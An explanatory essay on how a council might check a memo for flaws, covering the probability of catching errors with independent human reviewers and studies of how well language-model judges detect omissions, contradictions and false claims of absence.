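If n reviewers work independently and each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three reviewers who each have a 50% chance, that is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

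This is too optimistic if some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw but only a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Each reviewer still finds 50% of the flaws on average. Together, three such reviewers would find 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of the easy flaws but only 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the hard ones, or about 63.5% overall. The council would need 14 such reviewers to pass 87.5%.

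Now suppose the council finds someone with the opposite strengths, who finds 90% of the flaws the others find hard and 10% of the ones they find easy. She and one of the original reviewers would together miss any given flaw only 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9), so they would find 91% of the flaws. Real people are rarely such perfect opposites, but the example shows why a second reviewer from outside the department may be worth more than several from inside it, since five officers who all have broadband at home may all forget the residents who don't.

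Basili and colleagues' results give a rough check on the formula. On the everyday systems in 1995, single readers using their usual method found 24.6% of the defects. At that rate, three independent readers would together find about 57%, but the combined lists from groups of three contained only 48%. Single readers with roles found 32.1%, so three independent readers would find 69%, and the combined lists contained 62%. In both cases, the readers' findings overlapped more than independent readers' would, though the excess was a little smaller with roles. The groups seem to have improved mostly because each reader found more, which fits Regnell and colleagues' doubts about whether readers with different roles find different defects.

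Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound memos, at least one of them will flag 27.1% of the sound memos. It is better to have someone check every flag against the memo and the file, even if only one reviewer raised it, than to act only when at least two reviewers agree. Requiring two to agree would cut false alarms to 2.8% of sound memos, but if each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, the group would also find only 50% of flaws, the same as one reviewer working alone. Flags from a reviewer with unusual knowledge would be the most likely to be lost, because nobody else would support them.

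Reviewers may not need to meet. Porter and Votta compared the faults that professional developers found alone with those their teams recorded after a meeting. On average, teams first reported 5.0% of the known faults at the meeting and failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found. The net loss was too small to distinguish from no effect. Some members may have forgotten a real fault or let others talk them out of it. Removing false alarms could be a good reason to meet, but the researchers didn't measure whether the meetings did so.

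The reviewers of the memo can therefore work separately and send their written lists to one person, who merges them and records a reason for every item she drops. If they saw each other's lists first, a reviewer who read "no problems found" might stop looking. Three one-hour reviews take three hours of staff time, plus the time to merge the lists. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) found universal agreement that inspections are effective but considered their economics uncertain. A council could keep three reviewers for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling the library building, and use one for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the library's opening hours.

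## Using AI to help reviewers find omissions and contradictions

Checking a memo with a language model costs much less than an hour of staff time, so a council could afford to do it even for memos that don't merit three human reviewers. The officer might give a second model the memo and the file and ask, "Is anything missing?" LLM judges do badly with this question, but they do better when someone breaks it into smaller ones.

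### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor prompt

Fox and colleagues built eight versions of an LLM judge. Some versions checked only whether the transcript of a consultation supported the clinical note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each version either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and did this either once or eight times with the answers combined.

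The researchers first gave the judges an easy test, using 495 of their 500 pairs of notes. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note in a pair the worse verdict, counting ties as half, and called this paired discrimination. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

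A council has no sound copy of its memo to compare it with, so it needs to know how often a judge flags a text seen on its own. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the sound ones. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones. An officer would learn almost nothing from whether one of these designs flagged a memo.

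The likely reason is that an omission gives the model nothing to look up. If the memo claims that visitor numbers have halved, the model can search the file for support, but the memo has no sentence about the missing school to check. Fox and colleagues cite a test from outside medicine, AbsenceBench, in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models found insertions much more reliably than deletions, but improved a lot when the researchers marked each deletion. The council can't do this because it would have to know what was missing to place the marker.

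*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models detected a planted extra item six to seven times as often as a planted omission. The difference was smaller after subtracting the rate of false alarms on sound lists, which left 30 percentage points for extra items and 9 for omissions. The 9 points could be due to chance.

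Rewording the prompt can make a model flag more texts, both with and without errors. Fox and colleagues gave one AI judge 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error labelled by doctors. None of these errors was an omission. When the prompt also told the judge to check for completeness, it flagged 96.8% of the texts with errors, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the error-free texts, up from 52.8%. With a different judge, however, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. That judge still flagged 12.1% of sound notes.

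### Checking the source fact by fact

Chen and colleagues also found that models were better at judging items one at a time than at listing all the ones that fit a rule. In one task, a model had to pick out the words in a short list that fitted a rule, such as containing a double letter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models of increasing size scored from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged each word separately, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed all the matching words at once.

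The remedy that Fox and colleagues tested uses the same strength. Applied to the council's memo, it would work like this:

1. A model lists the important facts in the file without seeing the memo.
2. Another call to a model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others.
3. A model checks, for each fact, whether the memo includes it fully, partly or not at all, and looks again at any that seem absent.
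4. The software flags the memo if any fact with the grade "critical" is absent.

A model can answer "Does the memo mention that a school uses the branch?" much more easily than "Is anything missing?", because the first question specifies what to look for.

The rule in the last step makes a large difference. The clinical notes had about 38 facts to check, so leaving out one changed the share of facts covered by less than three percentage points. Sound notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On notes set aside for testing, a cutoff based on this share caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts used the same answers and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. On the full set of constructed notes, it caught 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A memo reported to cover 93% of the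 file could therefore still omit a critical fact.

The researchers found a second version of the method partly by accident. They used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results, and the best prompt had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. It did poorly until they gave the model room to reason before answering. Using a single call per note, it then caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the version with separate calls. However, it returns only a score, so an officer who received a 9 out of 10 would still have to find the omission herself. The version with separate calls would show her that the school was missing.

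A model detects omissions better when it has to give a verdict on each fact in a list than when it is only given the list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. If the officer pastes a list of groups into a chat, she should therefore ask for an answer and a page number for each group, as a good checklist would require of her.

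When the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else, the single call flagged only four of 57 notes and the version with separate calls flagged none. The version with separate calls was also poor at detecting added errors, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the memo. A council that used it would need another check for unsupported statements.

### What happened on real notes

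Fox and colleagues also ran three of their methods on 261 notes from their census of AI scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error.

| Method | Constructed notes with an omission flagged | Constructed sound notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
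| Fact by fact, separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact by fact, single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose because real notes omit more facts. The version with separate calls judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note and 1.1 from each constructed note. Some apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions, because the census applied a strict standard.

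If 15 of 100 notes had an omission, which is about the rate in the census, the version with separate calls would correctly flag 8 notes and wrongly flag 19. The single call would correctly flag 13 and wrongly flag 38. With a stricter cutoff chosen on the real notes, the single call caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, so an office would have to set the cutoff on its own documents. The flags were fairly informative. The version with separate calls flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them a flag named the verified fact, according to an automated comparison of the wording.

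The team has a commercial interest in this subject. Fox, the lead author, lists an address at Composo, an AI evaluation company, and one of the judges in the study came from the team's production system. Such a company could benefit from a finding that ordinary judges fail and better-designed ones work. But the team reported that its production judge scored only 0.52 on omissions, and it released the benchmark and prompts for others to check.

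The test may also favour the fact-by-fact method, because the researchers built the notes from lists of facts much like those the method uses. They respond that a cruder version with different prompts was just as good at telling flawed notes from sound ones. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the method every time. But the doctor co-wrote the paper, and no outside clinician has assessed the results.

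### How CARE chooses which sentences to show

In CARE, the software from Bedi and colleagues, a model rates each source sentence five times as essential, relevant or not relevant, and separately as covered, partly covered or omitted. The software turns the average ratings into two scores between 0 and 1, one for importance and one for how likely the sentence is to be missing. It flags the sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. In the council's file, "our pupils have no other library" should reach both. The school's postal address would score too low for importance, as would a savings figure that the memo repeats for likelihood of being missing.

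The developers have to choose the two thresholds together, because each one screens out some true omissions. If an importance threshold lets through 90% of the true omissions and a threshold for missing content lets through 80% of those, only 72% pass both. Bedi and colleagues tried setting the importance threshold first and then adding a threshold for missing content that they hadn't tested with it. They aimed to leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average, but this approach left between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document.

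CARE instead tries pairs of thresholds on documents with known omissions. It starts with pairs that flag almost everything and moves towards pairs that flag fewer sentences, stopping at the first pair that fails a statistical test. Among the pairs that passed, it uses the one that flags the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that the average share of unflagged omissions is at most 15%. The test needs at least 19 documents, because even a perfect result on n documents gives a p-value of 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 19.

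The guarantee applies only to the average over many similar documents, and GPT-5 determined what counted as an omission. CARE met its target in all five types of document, but it left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of the long documents. A council couldn't conclude from the guarantee that CARE had flagged the school's letter.

Reviewers also have a lot to read:

| Source document | Average sentences | Sentences flagged | Share flagged |
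|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Hospital records | 115 | 71 | 62% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 236 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 | 72% |

Clinicians working without help took 8.4 seconds per sentence. At that rate, reading only the flagged sentences in a record for a discharge summary would take about 33 minutes, compared with 50 for the whole record. Saving 17 minutes is worthwhile, but it is probably less than a manager would expect from a tool that points out omissions.

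Better software alone wouldn't reduce this burden much. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as omissions, so any tool would have to show a reader more than half of the record to include 90% of them. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the records, so they could hardly have included everything that GPT-5 labelled as an omission. A council would need a narrower definition of an omission, such as a missing fact that could change a councillor's vote. Bedi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to severe omissions, which would be a step in this direction.

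### Groups that no source mentions

Neither CARE nor the fact-by-fact method can detect that the memo omits the residents who have no internet at home. CARE can only flag sentences in the source file, and none of them mentions these residents. The fact-by-fact method takes its list of facts from the same file. If the memo included every fact in the file, even a perfect version of either tool would find no omissions.

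The officer could instead ask a model to list everyone a library closure might affect, without giving it the file. The model may well name people without internet, because much has been written about why people use libraries. But the list would come from what the model learned in training, and she would have no document to check it against. A person still has to decide whether each suggested group exists in the town and matters to the decision.

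The results from Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt that such a list would be complete. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering cut the gap between judging items and listing them from 0.26 to 0.01 when a short rule defined the set, but no short rule defines everyone whom a closure affects. These experiments used word lists and computer code, so they are only indirect evidence about stakeholders. Still, they suggest a sensible division of work in which people and models both propose groups, and a model then checks the memo for each group on the combined list.

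### Finding contradictions with a model

Contradictions are easier for models to find than omissions, because both statements are in the text. Lovering and colleagues tested 11 models on FIND, a set of 375 documents, each with one inconsistency planted by financial experts. GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%, and no other model found more than 53%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

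| Type of document | Average length in tokens | Planted inconsistencies GPT-5 found | GPT-5's suggestions that experts judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 65% |
| Credit reports on planned bonds | 12,000 | 67% | 46% |
| Company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 42% |
| Municipal bond documents | 123,000 | 43% | 66% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 43% |

GPT-5's detection rate fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens in a document. A two-page memo is shorter than any document tested, so GPT-5 may do better on one. It found 54% of flaws in a document's structure, such as a reference to the wrong table, compared with 68% of inconsistencies in numbers. All the models missed the same 78 inconsistencies, about a fifth of the total, so running several models wouldn't have helped with those.

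AI may find naturally occurring inconsistencies harder to detect than planted ones. In 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, GPT-5 found it in 12. On 45 financial reports with errors that analysts had noticed, mostly in long tables, the best models scored only 7% to 11%. A spreadsheet is probably a better way for an officer to check whether the rows of a table add up.

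On average, experts judged 52.5% of GPT-5's suggestions to be real inconsistencies. It made about 2.6 suggestions per document, so a reader would have to dismiss roughly one per document. Lovering and colleagues argue that a tool with many false alarms can still be useful, because inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify. This seems right for the promise to staff and the six job cuts, which the officer could compare in a minute once a model had quoted both. The argument is weaker for more technical documents, where two financial experts agreed on only 59% of the suggestions before discussing them.

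Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether a model could tell which statement was false, because the answer often depends on information outside the document. They left user studies to future work, so their results show what models can find but not how much they help reviewers.

### Written critiques and false claims of absence

Researchers have also trained models to write criticisms for human reviewers. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI did this for summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would have missed. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for code. It caught many bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

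Newer models can criticise whole research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models, which could also search the papers' supplementary files and code.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
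|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About one in six of the models' criticisms was wrong, but their correct criticisms were more often significant than those in the human reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. This limit may have helped the models' averages by letting them leave out their weaker points.

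Of the models' criticisms, 26% were unlike any that a human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. But when the researchers compared pairs of criticisms, two models had made the same one in 21% of pairs, and two people in 3%. A council that asked three models about its memo would therefore get less varied criticism than if it asked three people.

A model can also wrongly report that something is missing. Kim and colleagues traced most of the incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses, one of which was losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files. A model with this weakness could easily report material as missing when it is in an appendix.

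The scribe census provides more direct evidence. Fox and colleagues examined 40 suggested omissions that their panel of models had rejected. For about a quarter, the reason for rejection was that the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. In a smaller sample of 15, this was never the reason, so the true share is uncertain.

False claims of absence can take longer to refute than false claims of contradiction. In the study of research papers, one AI criticism was that a chemistry paper described no safeguard for a calculation that could fail. To confirm this, a scientist would have to search the paper, its supplementary files and its code, whereas a suggested contradiction comes with two sentences to compare. The officer could save some time by having the model quote the closest passage in the memo before it calls anything missing.

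### Source passages or an AI's explanation

A tool can show reviewers the evidence or give them its own assessment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in a study of 162 members of the public. The participants checked AI answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. The questions were about three science news articles, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

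The published averages show how often people accepted an answer and how often they judged one correctly. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, we can estimate how many wrong and correct answers each group rejected.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | Correct answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
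| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they differed greatly in how well they caught errors. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, so they did well on the correct answers but missed more than half of the wrong ones. They were as confident as the others and had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

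However, the comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong. A model prompted to look for faults might have helped people more. Irons and colleagues suggest explanations that give arguments for and against an answer. Earlier work indicates that these may reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

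This experiment didn't test omissions, but Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working from passages were faster than people with the full text but missed more key information. That weakness matters more for omissions. A tool that searches the file for paragraphs matching each claim in the memo will help the officer check those claims, but it isn't designed to find the school's letter. To help with omissions, a tool has to start from the file and show her what the memo doesn't cover, as CARE does.

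### When a reviewer checks only the flags

An officer given a list of flagged problems may check those and stop looking. The clinicians in the CARE reader study kept looking, but an officer with forty memos to approve has a stronger reason to treat the list as complete.

If the clinicians had looked only at the flags and judged them in the same way, they would have marked 38.0% of the omissions, fewer than the 50.4% they marked without software. Even if they had accepted every correct flag, they would have marked only 56.7%.

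The risk is greater with a tool that raises few flags. If the officer relied on one that flagged a quarter of the flawed memos, she would approve the other three quarters, including some she would have caught by reading the file. The council could show her the flags only after she finishes her own search, but then the tool would save her little or no time.
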